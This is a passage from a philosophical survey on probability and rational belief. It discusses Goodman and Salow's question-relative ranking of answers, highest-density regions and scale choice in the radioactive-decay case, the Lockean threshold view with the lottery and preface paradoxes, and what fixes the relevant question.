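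Bayesian statisticians call such a set a highest-density region, and often use one to summarise a distribution. Goodman and Salow consider this agreement with statistical practice an attraction of their account. Evans and Jang (2024) point out in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* that a highest-density region also has the smallest volume of any region with the required probability. For a single quantity like weight, volume is length. If a region included a thin slice of weights with lower probability density and left out an equally probable slice with higher density, we could shorten the region by swapping them, because the denser slice is narrower.

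Bjorn can also use density to combine measurements. Suppose he had no idea of his weight before the first weighing and now steps on a second, equally good scale. The new bell curve is centred on the average of the two readings, and its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. If the second scale reads 177.4, he believes that he weighs within about 1.4 pounds of 176.4, or between 175.0 and 177.8. He no longer believes that he weighs at most 177.4 pounds, although the second reading was compatible with everything he had believed. Goodman and Salow calculate that something like this happens more than a third of the time.

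Some earlier problems remain. If someone has no idea what time it is and has not yet looked at an unmarked clock, every position of the hour hand has the same density, so all the positions tie, like the sequences of 100 fair flips. Another problem arises when only some answers have a probability of zero. Goodman and Salow recommend comparing two answers by probability if at least one has a positive probability, and by density otherwise. Suppose the owner of the computer asks exactly how long it will take to start, if it starts at all. "It will never start" has a probability of 0.00001 and every exact time has a probability of zero, so "never" ranks first, and she can't believe that her computer will start unless failure has a probability of exactly zero.

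### An atom that may decay at once

Ranking by density also requires a choice of scale. Converting pounds to kilograms doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every density by the same number. But as *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) notes, a highest-density region generally doesn't remain one after a nonlinear change of scale. The choice hardly matters for Bjorn, because ranking weights by their density over the logarithm of weight would move the interval he believes in up by less than a hundredth of a pound.

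It matters much more in a case that Goodman and Salow call Decay. Someone has just created a radioactive atom, of a kind that takes one year on average to decay. The probability that it survives for more than x years is e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718, and the density at x years is also e⁻ˣ. The density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the highest-density region starts at zero and ends at the x for which

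1 − e⁻ˣ = 0.95

With t = 0.95, this gives x = ln 20, or about 3.0, so an observer who ranks exact decay times this way believes that the atom will decay within about 3.0 years. She can't rule out decay in the next second, although its probability is only about 3 in 100 million.

Now suppose she ranks the times by their density over the logarithm of time. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances correspond to equal ratios, so the interval from one day to two days is as wide as the interval from one year to two years. The probability that the atom decays is about 0.003 in the first interval and about 0.23 in the second. The probability density on this scale is therefore much lower near a day than near a year.

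To find the density at any time x, consider the short interval from x to 1.01x. It has the same width on the logarithmic scale whatever x is. In years its width is 0.01x, so its probability is about 0.01x × e⁻ˣ. The density over the logarithm of time is therefore proportional to

x × e⁻ˣ

This rises from zero, peaks at one year and then falls, so the observer discards very short times as well as very long ones. The limits a and b of the times she keeps must be equally dense and have a probability of 0.95 between them:

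a × e⁻ᵃ = b × e⁻ᵇ and e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ = 0.95

The solution is a ≈ 0.042 and b ≈ 4.77. The atom has a probability of about 0.0415 of decaying within 0.042 years and about 0.0085 of decaying after 4.77 years, which add up to the required 0.05. She therefore believes that it will decay between about 0.04 and 4.8 years from now, and so believes that it will survive at least another 15 days.

Both of these beliefs have a probability of 0.95. Switching to the logarithmic scale rules out the first 15 days and adds the equally probable period from 3.0 to 4.8 years. The observer's evidence, threshold and question are the same in both cases, and so is the partition, since its cells are the exact times of decay. When the answers form a continuum, beliefs therefore also depend on how the theorist assigns numbers to those answers, even though ranking the answers to a question was supposed to make the description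 of the worlds irrelevant.

### What speaks for the logarithmic scale

Goodman and Salow prefer the logarithmic scale. They think the observer should believe that the atom will neither decay at once nor last for a very long time, and compare this to our expectations about when we will next feel the urge to sneeze or hear from someone who writes only occasionally. They also call the scale mathematically natural and say that people perceive durations logarithmically, according to a large body of psychological research.

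They also take her question to be how much longer the atom will last, not how long it will last in total. If she asked about its total lifetime after it had survived for a year, the answer with the highest probability density would be that it decays immediately, even on the logarithmic scale. Her ranking of answers about the time remaining never changes, because an atom that has survived is no closer to decaying than a new one, so she can always believe that it will survive for another 15 days.

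As a result, she changes her beliefs when she learns something she already believed. After 15 days without a decay, she starts to believe that the atom will survive another 15, and stops believing that it will decay within 4.77 years of its creation. Goodman and Salow accept this, and in *Epistemology Normalized* they describe similar cases. Someone who has had the same bus driver every day for months should believe each day that she will have the same driver tomorrow, but also that the driver will change eventually. They think that denying that she should have the first belief would lead to scepticism about projecting observed patterns into the future.

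These judgements are plausible, but the choice of scale doesn't explain them very well. Goodman and Salow say they need to choose the measuring function in a certain way to predict that the atom will last a while, so their choice depends on the belief it is meant to explain. Psychology provides independent support for the choice, but it is hard to see why a creature that perceived durations differently should have different beliefs about when an atom will decay, given the same evidence.

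The logarithmic scale also can't account for every case of this kind. In one, someone repeatedly flips 100 fair coins at once until they all land heads. Goodman and Salow think an observer should believe that this won't happen on the first trial, where its probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But every number of trials has a positive probability, and "one" is the most probable, so the observer can't rule it out. A measuring function doesn't help, because it matters only when answers have a probability of zero. She would have to ask a coarser question, such as how many digits the number of trials has. Similarly, someone who asks on which day the atom will decay can't rule out today, because today is the most probable day.

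The logarithmic scale does have one real advantage. Squaring or cubing a quantity merely stretches its logarithm, and taking the reciprocal reverses it, so someone who uses logarithms will reach the same beliefs about a cube whether she asks about its edge or its volume. Other scales for the atom don't agree in this way:

| Scale | Density proportional to | Belief at t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in years | e⁻ˣ | It will decay within 3.0 years |
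| Logarithm of time | x × e⁻ˣ | It will decay between 0.04 and 4.8 years from now |
| Reciprocal of time | x² × e⁻ˣ | It will decay between 0.05 and 10.7 years from now |
| Probability of decaying sooner | a constant | None beyond the evidence |

The last scale assigns to each time the probability that the atom decays before then. Intervals of equal length on this scale are equally probable by construction, so all the answers tie.

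Evans and Shakhatreh (2008), in *Optimal properties of some Bayesian inferences*, show that under mild conditions any interval with the required probability is the highest-density region on some scale. To get a particular interval, one picks a scale on which the probability density falls with distance from the interval's middle. On one such scale, the observer believes that the atom will decay between about 0.01 and 3.2 years from now. Scales chosen this way look artificial, but Evans and Shakhatreh say that it isn't clear in general how to rule them out.

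Logarithms also cannot be the right choice for every quantity. Goodman and Salow's own example of a bell curve concerns the difference in weight between an apple and an orange, which can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

### Replacing length with another measure

Statisticians have long known about this problem. Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, illustrate it with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. Every possible chance starts with the same probability density, and the coin then lands heads once. The density is now highest at a chance of 1. If we instead describe the coin by its odds of heads to tails, the density is highest at odds corresponding to a chance of only 1/3, which one would hardly expect to be the most plausible value after seeing heads. If we use the logarithm of the odds, the highest density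 corresponds to a chance of 2/3.

Druilhet and Marin find "no clear justification" for using ordinary length to measure regions. One can instead choose a reference measure, which assigns sizes to sets of answers, and define density as probability per unit of that size. Once the reference measure is fixed, relabelling the answers leaves the densities unchanged, because each set keeps both its probability and its size. In *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, Jermyn (2005) similarly distinguishes independence from the choice of coordinates, which a problem needs to be mathematically well defined, from the substantial issue of whether results should also stay the same when the quantity itself is transformed. In Decay, the substantive choice is whether the step from one day to two counts as the same size as the step from one year to two. Whether to write a time as a number of years or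 as a logarithm is only a matter of labels.

Druilhet and Marin use a measure named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, following a suggestion by Rousseau and Robert. *Tree based credible set estimation* (2020) also describes this suggestion. Roughly, two values of an unknown quantity are far apart under this measure if data would easily distinguish them. If Bjorn's scale is equally precise at every weight, the measure agrees with ordinary length in pounds. If the scale's typical error were proportional to the weight, the measure would agree with length on the logarithmic scale.

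This is a principled way to choose a scale for measurements, but it doesn't apply to the atom. The Jeffreys measure depends on how an unknown quantity affects the data, and no data bear on when this atom will decay. If the atom's average lifetime were unknown and we had observed similar atoms, the measure would give a logarithmic scale for the average, but the observer already knows the average. An alternative by José-Miguel Bernardo, which *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) recommends for its invariance, has the same limitation. It keeps the values with the smallest expected loss, where the loss from reporting a value depends on how much the probabilities of the data under that value differ from those under the true one.

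Evans and Shakhatreh use the prior as the reference measure. They divide each answer's density given the evidence by its density beforehand, and rank answers by this ratio, which Evans and Jang call the relative belief ratio. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The region made up of the highest-ranked answers has the smallest prior probability among regions with the required probability given the evidence. In one of their examples, two coins of unknown bias are flipped five times each, and one lands heads four times and the other once. For the probability that both coins land heads on their next flips, the usual 95 per cent region runs from 0.008 to 0.447, and Evans and Shakhatreh's runs from 0.028 to 0.501.

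However, the ratio measures how much the evidence favours an answer, not how plausible the answer is given everything one knows. Suppose that before stepping on his scale, Bjorn had reason to expect a weight of around 172 pounds, with a standard deviation of one pound. After the scale reads 175.4, his probability density is highest at 173.7, halfway between 172 and 175.4, but the ratio is highest at 175.4, as if he had known nothing beforehand. In Decay, the observer has learned nothing beyond the setup, so the ratio is the same for every time and she has no belief about which time is correct.

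Evans and Jang also point out that people always measure with finite accuracy, so one can replace exact values with a grid of small intervals, each with a positive probability. This avoids comparing answers that each have probability zero, but someone who ranks the intervals by probability still has to choose the intervals. Immediate decay ranks highest if the intervals span equal numbers of hours, but not if they span equal ratios.

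A central interval, another common region, needs no measure of size. It leaves out equal probabilities at both ends, so it depends only on the order of the answers and stays the same on every scale that preserves this order. For the atom, cutting off 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end leaves the times from about 0.025 to 3.7 years. The observer can thus believe that the atom will last at least nine days, without choosing between years and logarithms.

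A drawback of central intervals is that they can include answers that the evidence almost rules out. If Bjorn knew that the suitcase he was holding weighed either about 20 pounds or about 60, the central interval for its weight would include 40 pounds. Central intervals also require a range of answers with two ends, which the positions of a clock's hand don't have.

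## Can belief depend on the probability of propositions and ignore worlds altogether?

Every rule so far has ranked worlds, answers or exact values, and its results depended on how someone had divided or measured them. The Lockean view uses no ranking and holds that a person should believe exactly those propositions whose probability is at least a threshold t. Richard Foley developed the view in 1993 and named it after John Locke, who had made similar remarks about degrees of assent. Goodman and Salow agree that whatever a person believes has a probability of at least t, but they hold that she needn't believe everything that probable.

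The Lockean view avoids the problem of individuation. Refining the worlds never changes the probability of a proposition that could already be expressed, so it never changes whether a Lockean believes it. With a threshold of t = 0.99, the computer's owner believes that her computer will turn on, however many digits it might display. With t = 0.95, the observer of the hundred fair flips believes both that there will be between 40 and 60 heads and that the first heads will come within five flips, and she doesn't have to choose a question first.

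A Lockean also doesn't have to choose a scale for quantities such as time. Take again the radioactive atom that lasts a year on average. At t = 0.95, a Lockean believes that it will decay within 3.0 years and that it will last at least 15 days. Goodman and Salow's rule gave one of these beliefs on the ordinary scale and the other on the logarithmic scale. But the probability that both are true is only about 0.91, so the Lockean doesn't believe that the atom will decay between 15 days and 3.0 years from now, and her beliefs violate closure.

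### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that such beliefs can even contradict each other. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold t is 0.99. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so a Lockean believes of each ticket that it will lose, but she is also certain that one of them will win. The same contradiction arises for any t below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

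In the preface paradox, the beliefs can be about unrelated matters. Suppose a historian's book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. With a threshold of t = 0.95, she believes each claim, but she also believes that the book contains a mistake, because the probability that every claim is true is only about 0.049. If the book had made only 100 claims, this probability would have been about 0.37. She would then have believed neither that the book contained a mistake nor that it was free of mistakes, and her beliefs would have violated closure without being inconsistent.

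When the threshold t is high, only a large set of Lockean beliefs can be inconsistent. Each belief is false with probability at most 1 − t. If k beliefs can't all be true, at least one is false in every world, so their probabilities of being false must sum to at least 1, which requires k(1 − t) to be at least 1. At t = 0.99, any 99 of a Lockean's beliefs are consistent with each other. At any threshold above one half, she never believes both a proposition and its negation.

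Violations of closure can involve far fewer beliefs. Goodman and Salow point out an odd case in which an observer watches a fair coin until it lands heads. At t = 0.99, her beliefs include the following:

| Proposition | Probability | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| It will take at most seven flips | about 0.992 | Yes |
| It won't take exactly seven flips | about 0.992 | Yes |
| It will take at most six flips | about 0.984 | No |

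Anyone who believes that it will take at most seven flips, and that it won't take exactly seven, seems committed to believing that it will take at most six. A Lockean can hold the first two beliefs without the third. If someone tells her that it took at most seven, though, she does come to believe that it took at most six, as she would under the simple theory. Her evidence has a probability of 1, so she can combine any belief with it without lowering that belief's probability, but the conjunction of two beliefs can be too improbable for her to believe.

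Bjorn's beliefs are odd too. After his scale reads 175.4 pounds, he believes, for every exact weight, that he doesn't weigh that much. At t = 0.95, he also believes that he weighs either less than 175.34 pounds or more than 175.46, because the range in between has a probability just under 0.05. Goodman and Salow object that belief aims at knowledge, and that one can't know that the most plausible possibilities don't obtain.

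Refining the worlds can still make a Lockean's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose t is 0.85 and Ida's worlds record only the two flips of her bent coin. Everything she believes is true in HH, so her beliefs are consistent. If her worlds also record three fair coins, HH splits into eight worlds with a probability of about 0.10 each. She now believes of each of her 32 worlds that it isn't the actual one. She keeps all her old beliefs, but her beliefs as a whole are now inconsistent.

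### Why no other function of probability helps

A short proof shows that no rule can make belief depend on probability alone and still satisfy closure, unless it gives up inductive belief. Suppose that whether a person believes a proposition depends only on its probability, and that she believes some proposition A whose probability, q, is less than 1.

1. Refine her worlds by recording where a fair spinner stops. The probability of A is still q, so she still believes A.
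2. Mark arcs on the dial, each covering a fraction 1 − q of the circumference, until they cover all of it. This takes finitely many arcs, which may overlap.
3. For each arc, the proposition that the spinner will stop outside it has a probability of q. Since she believes A, she must believe all these propositions as well.
4. The spinner has to stop somewhere, so these propositions can't all be true. By closure, she believes a contradiction.

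If Ida believes that her first flip will land heads, which has a probability of 0.9, ten arcs are enough. The computer owner's belief has a probability of 0.99999, so it takes 100,000 arcs.

The first step assumes that adding detail doesn't change what a person believes, which is the feature that made the Lockean view attractive. Leitgeb's stability rule satisfies closure because it lacks this feature. Under his rule, recording the spinner can make a person lose her belief in A.

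### Exceptions for lottery tickets

Many philosophers have tried to repair the Lockean view by saying that high probability is enough for belief unless a further condition, called a defeater, applies. The defeater is meant to rule out belief in propositions like "ticket number 1 will lose". John Pollock's defeater applies to any proposition that belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable propositions. Such a set is inconsistent, but removing any one member makes it consistent.

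This excludes nearly every proposition. Konstantin Genin explains why in *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology*, edited by Pettigrew and Weisberg (2019), using an example from Kevin Korb. Let A be any proposition that is highly probable but not certain. For each ticket in a large lottery, it is also highly probable that either A is false or the ticket will lose. Together with A, these propositions imply that every ticket will lose, which is impossible. So A belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of the kind Pollock describes, and one may not believe it. The same argument applies to every highly probable proposition except those with a probability of 1, so one may believe only those.

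Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, prove that a more ingenious defeater of this kind would fail too. They use two definitions:

- A property of propositions is *structural* if it is unaffected by any exchange of propositions that preserves conjunction, negation and probability.
- A property is *aggregative* if the conjunction of any two propositions that have it has it too.

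Suppose there are finitely many worlds, all equally probable, and some structural property is sufficient for an aggregative one. If even one proposition with a probability below 1 has the structural property, the contradiction has the aggregative property. So if rational acceptability is aggregative, a structural rule here must either forbid all uncertain beliefs or allow belief in a contradiction.

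The proof works by swapping worlds. Suppose four worlds are equally probable and a rule allows belief in {1, 2, 3}. Swapping world 4 with world 1 changes no probabilities but turns this proposition into {2, 3, 4}. Swapping world 4 with world 2 instead gives {1, 3, 4}, and swapping it with world 3 gives {1, 2, 4}. A structural rule has to allow belief in all four propositions, and no world belongs to all of them.

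The theorem covers a wide range of rules, because any condition defined purely in logical, set-theoretic and probabilistic terms is structural. Douven and Williamson also consider a weaker requirement, that beliefs be closed under conjunction only when the conjunction is consistent. Under this requirement, a person in the lottery could still combine her beliefs that tickets 1 to 999 will lose and conclude that ticket 1,000 will win. In general, some proposition no more probable than a single world becomes acceptable.

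### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption that worlds are equally probable matters. In Ida's original model, one can swap only HT and TH without changing any probabilities. The simple theory, which ranks worlds by probability, is structural and satisfies closure, yet still lets her believe that at least one flip will land heads. But one could split HH into 81 equal parts and HT and TH into nine each, leaving TT whole. She would then have 100 equally probable worlds, and the simple theory would avoid the contradiction only by allowing her no inductive beliefs.

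Douven and Williamson acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend straightforwardly to infinitely many worlds, but reply that worlds need only be specific enough to answer the questions relevant to a given application. They also prove a weaker result for cases where a finite set of equally probable worlds has nearly all the probability. If the remaining worlds together have a probability of at most ε, and a structural rule allows belief in some proposition with a probability below 1 − ε, closure leads to belief in a proposition with a probability of at most ε.

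Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, is not satisfied with the first reply, because some questions have infinitely many answers and worlds can be specific enough without being equally probable. He proves a version of the result for spaces that are countably additive and, like the probabilities in Savage's theory, atomless. In such a space, any proposition can be divided into equally probable parts. If A has a probability of 3/4, for example, one can divide it into three parts that are each as probable as its negation, and then swap these four parts as before.

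Smith's version requires the probability of A to be a ratio of whole numbers. It also covers only conditions that carry over to coarser models. If a proposition meets such a condition in a detailed model, it also meets it in any coarser model that can express the proposition. Smith notes that all the rules Douven and Williamson discuss have this feature, and finds it hard to imagine a well-motivated rule without it.

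The simple theory lacks this feature. When between one and ten balls are drawn from a bag, it allows the belief that at most nine will be drawn only if worlds record the balls' colours. But this doesn't help in an atomless space, where every world has probability zero, so they all tie.

Chandler (2010), in *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, argues that the original theorem doesn't really generalise the objections to particular defeaters and lacks the force claimed for it. He does credit the original paper with an exact characterisation of lottery propositions when all tickets have the same chance. In any case, a structural rule that works only when worlds have unequal probabilities is little help with the hundred fair flips.

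### Which assumption to give up

Someone who wants to avoid believing contradictions can give up closure, give up inductive belief, or let belief depend on more than probability.

Giving up inductive belief amounts to setting the threshold at 1. This satisfies closure for any finite number of beliefs, but Bjorn would still believe of each of infinitely many exact weights that it isn't his. A less sceptical version counts much more as evidence. Douven and Williamson mention Williamson's own theory, on which everything a person knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence. She can then be certain of many ordinary facts, but the theory doesn't explain how she came to know the ones that go beyond what she observed.

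Goodman and Salow let belief depend on a question as well as on probabilities. Swapping the sequence of 100 heads with a sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails changes no probabilities, but the two sequences give different answers to "How many heads will there be?" Belief relative to that question is therefore not structural, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Examples unrelated to closure also suggest that belief depends on more than probability. Genin describes a case from Lara Buchak in which a bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, 90 per cent of the buses in the area are blue and the rest are red. In the other, half are blue and half are red, and a witness who is 90 per cent reliable testifies that the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, so a Lockean has to treat them alike, but Buchak thinks it is rational to believe that the bus was blue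 only in the version with the witness.

### In defence of inconsistent beliefs

Kyburg gave up closure, and Lockeans today can say more in favour of doing so. The historian's attitude to her book seems reasonable, and it is hard to say which of her 300 claims she should stop believing. Makinson, who first described the preface paradox, returned to it in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012). He treats inconsistent beliefs as sometimes rational, looks for criteria for when one may keep them, and partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule. With probabilities, the loss is easy to calculate. If two premises each have a probability of at least 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.98, but the conjunction of a hundred such premises can have a probability of 0. A Lockean can therefore explain why short arguments from her beliefs are usually safe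 and long ones may not be.

Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, offers a more ambitious defence. Suppose a true belief is worth T, which is positive, a false one is worth F, which is negative, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. The expected value of believing p is

P(p) × T + (1 − P(p)) × F

This is positive exactly when P(p) is greater than −F/(T − F). A person maximises the expected sum of the values of her beliefs by believing every proposition whose probability is above this threshold and none whose probability is below it. Believing a proposition exactly at the threshold makes no difference to the expected sum. Kenny Easwaran had independently proved the same result.

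If T is 1 and F is −99, for instance, the threshold is 0.99. A Lockean who believes of each of 1,000 tickets that it will lose is certain to have 999 true beliefs and one false one, for a total score of 999 − 99 = 900. She knows that one of her beliefs is false, but also that she will score higher than if she suspended judgement about all the tickets, which would score zero.

Her beliefs don't expose her to a certain loss in betting either. Rothschild, in *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (2021), connects each belief with a willingness to pay t for a bet that returns 1 if the belief is true. At t = 0.99, bets on the lottery beliefs cost 990 and return 999, so inconsistent beliefs don't always lead to a certain loss. They sometimes do, since someone who believed both a proposition and its negation would pay 1.98 and get back 1. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance,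 Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, reports the general result. If people also sell bets at price t on propositions they don't believe, they avoid a certain loss exactly when their beliefs match the threshold t for some probability distribution.

The accuracy argument assumes that each belief has its own value, so someone who wants beliefs to form a single picture of the world may reject that assumption. Dorst shows that the argument still works under a weaker assumption than simply adding up the values of individual beliefs. He also remarks that Levi, who likewise had people maximise an expected value, avoided the Lockean conclusion only by requiring closure from the start. But Levi may have had a good reason to require closure, if people want beliefs they can use together as premises.

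Dorst also lets the values of truth and error vary from one proposition to another, so the threshold varies too. Rooyakkers suggests these values might depend on how informative a proposition is or how relevant it is to the question under discussion. A Lockean who accepts this no longer holds that belief depends on probability alone, and her beliefs may change with the question even if her evidence stays the same.

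Part of the disagreement is about what belief is. Dorst thinks that "believe" and "think" describe the same attitude, and observes that it sounds wrong to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is." He allows that there may be another important attitude, which aims at knowledge and provides premises for reasoning, but denies that it is belief. Goodman and Salow want to explain this other attitude, and maximising the accuracy of what people merely think doesn't determine what they may use as premises.

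## What determines which question is the relevant one?

Goodman and Salow need more than probabilities to explain the kind of belief they have in mind. They rank worlds by the probability of the answers true in them, so they also need a question. They call it urgent to say what determines this question, but leave the matter open.

### One bag and three questions

Their Bias Detection case, which uses a bag described earlier, shows how much depends on which question is relevant. The bag is equally likely to be unbiased, with five red balls and five black, or red-biased, with six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is red-biased by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each black ball multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

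After 149 draws, 89 of them red, the probability that the bag is red-biased is about 0.945. If the next ball is red, the probability rises to about 0.953, so at t = 0.95, and relative to the question "Is the bag red-biased?", she believes that it is. If the ball after that is black, the probability drops to about 0.943 and she loses the belief, although a black ball was compatible with everything she believed. Goodman and Salow consider this a decisive counterexample to the principle that discovering something compatible with all of one's beliefs never removes any of them. They find it intolerable to say that she can never learn the bias, because that would make it hard to see how inductive belief could be possible in science.

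Suppose she has made 150 draws, 90 of them red, and will make another 100. At t = 0.95, her beliefs depend on the question as follows:

| Question | Belief about the bag | Belief about the next 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bag red-biased? | It is | None |
| Is it red-biased, and how many of the next 100 draws will be red? | None | Between 48 and 72 will be red |
| Is it red-biased, and how exactly will each of the next 100 draws turn out? | None | None |

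Relative to the first question, all worlds with a red-biased bag rank together. They include worlds where the next twenty draws are all black, so she can't rule out that outcome, although its probability is only about one in 18 million. She can't rule out 27 black balls in a row either, and drawing them would lead her to believe that the bag is unbiased. So a discovery compatible with her beliefs would reverse her opinion.

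With the second question, she forms a sensible belief about the draws but no longer believes that the bag is biased, because the red-biased bag's probability is now spread over many answers. Those more probable than "unbiased, with 50 red" add up to only about 0.940, so she has to keep that answer too. With the third question, all sequences from the unbiased bag are equally probable. The more probable sequences from the biased bag add up to about 0.948, just short of the threshold, so she keeps every sequence the unbiased bag could produce, which is every possible sequence. If she didn't know how many draws she would make, this question would also skew her beliefs towards fewer draws, as in the earlier example with one to ten draws.

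### Whose question is it?

One candidate is the question under discussion, the one that people in a conversation are trying to answer. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has defended a similar view about knowledge. On this view, the relevant question depends on what the people describing the belief are discussing. If two technicians are discussing whether a computer will turn on, they can truly say that its owner believes it will, whatever she is wondering about.

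However, the question under discussion is sometimes too coarse. Goodman points to cases where people are investigating whether a coin is fair, but only a finer question, such as how many times it will land heads, gives plausible results about their beliefs. Similarly, people trying to find out whether the bag is biased would surely agree that the next twenty draws won't all be black. A defender of this candidate can reply that mentioning the twenty draws raises a new question, but must then explain when that happens.

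A second candidate is the question a person is answering when she offers an opinion. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) argues that to think something is, roughly, to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. On this view, a guess is rational if it is in a certain sense not arbitrary, and a rational guess can have a probability as low as you like. Holguín also defends the claim that what people think is, in many cases, literally a choice.

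Goodman adopts a version of this proposal for reports about what people think and how confident they are. When someone offers an opinion in answer to a question, we should typically use that question to interpret such reports about her. Suppose Ann is about to flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and we ask how many flips it will take. She might naturally answer "just one" or "at most five", but "not two" would be strange, even though its probability is 0.75. On Goodman's account, if an opinion offered as an answer includes one possible answer, it also includes every more probable one. "At most five" fits this pattern, but "not two" leaves out the second most probable answer while including less probable ones.

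He also uses the ranking to define degrees of confidence. Ann's confidence in a proposition is the probability of the largest set of answers, counting down from the top of the ranking, that entails it. For "not two" this set contains only "one", so her confidence is 0.5. Goodman finds some support for such rankings in how people talk. If Joey is fairly confident that Gohar will win a squash tournament, and even more confident that the winner will be Gohar or El Sherbini, many speakers infer that El Sherbini is his second guess, though Goodman warns that not everyone shares this judgement.

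On this proposal, the conversation the believer is in determines the question. This works well for someone who is answering a question, but it doesn't cover someone who isn't. The proposal also concerns a weaker attitude than the one Goodman and Salow are trying to explain. With the weaker attitude, a person may think, relative to one question, that a marble is blue and, relative to another, that it isn't. This can't happen with the stronger attitude if its probability threshold is above one half, because a proposition and its negation can't both be that probable.

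On a third approach, the relevant question depends on the believer. Seth Yalcin, in a 2018 paper, and Daniel Hoek have developed theories on which beliefs are answers to questions, and which questions a person has answers to depends on the distinctions she draws. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal explain in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that these theories usually represent a belief state as a set of pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer to it. Someone believes A relative to Q if A is an answer to Q and her state pairs Q with an answer that entails A. In their example, Chip may believe that a security code is 107 relative to the question of what the code is. He need not believe everything that follows from this, such as that the code is a prime number, because he may never have considered whether it is.

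This explains why real people don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs, but not which question to use in a ranking by probability. If a person's concepts determined the question, the question would often be too fine. Someone watching a hundred coin flips has the concepts to distinguish every sequence, but relative to the question of which exact sequence comes up, she can't believe anything about the outcome.

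A person's interests are a better candidate, and Levi appealed to interests when he let scientists choose a partition according to what they wanted to find out. But suppose the computer's owner has bet on which ten-digit number it will display. The number now interests her most, and relative to that question she no longer believes that the computer will turn on. It would be odd if placing a bet could make her lose that belief. We could say that she is still interested in whether the computer will turn on, but then she has two questions, and we still have to decide which one is relevant when we say what she believes.

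(The psychological version of the idea is itself unsettled. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *Why is Cognition Question-Sensitive?*, discusses a picture of the mind as an active inquirer, and prefaces the paper with a note that he no longer believes most of its claims.)

Goodman and Salow prefer the view that the relevant question varies with the context in which someone says what a person believes. An advantage is that a bet doesn't by itself change what we can truly say the owner believes. But the view fits less well with the role of belief in reasoning, because the owner may be deciding which premises to rely on when nobody is describing her beliefs. Something about her own situation then has to determine the question.

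One could also rank worlds along several dimensions by using several questions at once. In an appendix, Goodman suggests counting one world as at least as plausible as another only if it is at least as plausible relative to every question in some set. However, one would then have to choose which questions belong in the set.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

Some questions seem to make knowledge too easy, no matter who supplies them. On Goodman and Salow's account, a person knows whatever holds in every world that is either compatible with her beliefs or at least as plausible as the actual one. (A stricter version also includes worlds that are less plausible than the actual one, but not sufficiently less plausible.) Relative to the question "Is p true?", she therefore knows p as long as p is true and probable enough. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that this may be objectionable because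 of Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge.

We can see the difficulty by changing the numbers in the example of Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Suppose the evidence makes it 97 per cent probable that Nogot owns one, 2 per cent that neither does and 1 per cent that Havit does. In fact Nogot has been pretending to own a Ford, and Havit owns one. Let t be 0.95.

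If we ask only whether one of the two owns a Ford, the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.98 and is true, so we know it. That seems wrong, since our evidence is almost entirely about Nogot, who doesn't own one. We get a better result if we ask which of them, if either, owns a Ford. The actual world, where Havit owns one, is then less plausible than the world where neither does. The second world is therefore possible for all we know, so we don't know that one of them owns a Ford.

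Goodman and Salow mention two replies. We could deny that any context supplies questions of the form "Is p true?", or we could accept that knowledge is sometimes this easy to get. The first reply would rule out questions like "Will the computer turn on?" and "Is the bag red-biased?", which Goodman and Salow rely on to avoid scepticism. Excluding only the troublesome questions would be hard to justify, because whether one of two people owns a Ford is an ordinary thing to ask. The second reply fits more easily with the rest of their account. Its defenders can add that once we mention Nogot's deception, we are no longer asking the simple question, which would explain why it then sounds wrong to say that we knew.

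### Can one find a question for every verdict?

That last move raises the more general worry that a theorist who can change the question at will might accommodate any judgement about any case. Suppose the threshold t is above one half, and take any proposition A whose probability is at least t. Relative to "Is A true?", a person believes A, because "yes" reaches the threshold by itself. Conversely, anything she believes relative to any question has a probability of at least t. So the propositions she believes relative to some question are exactly those that a Lockean would have her believe. If nothing restricts the choice of question, Goodman and Salow's theory differs from the Lockean view only in which beliefs she may combine.

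Goodman and Salow reply that choosing a question commits us to a set of predictions. If we choose "Is the bag red-biased?" to explain why someone believes that it is, we must accept that in the same context she has no belief about the coming draws. We can rule out some accounts of how the question is determined by comparing these predictions with our judgements about which belief reports are true in which contexts. This constrains the choice of account, but only weakly if the context can change between judgements.

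They suggest that reporting a belief may itself change the context to one with a question relative to which the report is true. They also suggest that the reversals in Bias Detection, like the paparazzo's loss of belief, may be "elusive", a term from David Lewis, who held that attending to a possibility of error can change what we may truly say people know. When we think about the 27 black balls, we tend to adopt a question that distinguishes between sequences of draws, and relative to that question there is no such reversal.

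But this makes the theory harder to test, because noticing a conflict between two beliefs is enough to change the question and remove the conflict. To check whether the question really changes, we would need evidence other than the conflict itself. Judgements about which answers sound natural, like those about Ann's coin, might provide it.

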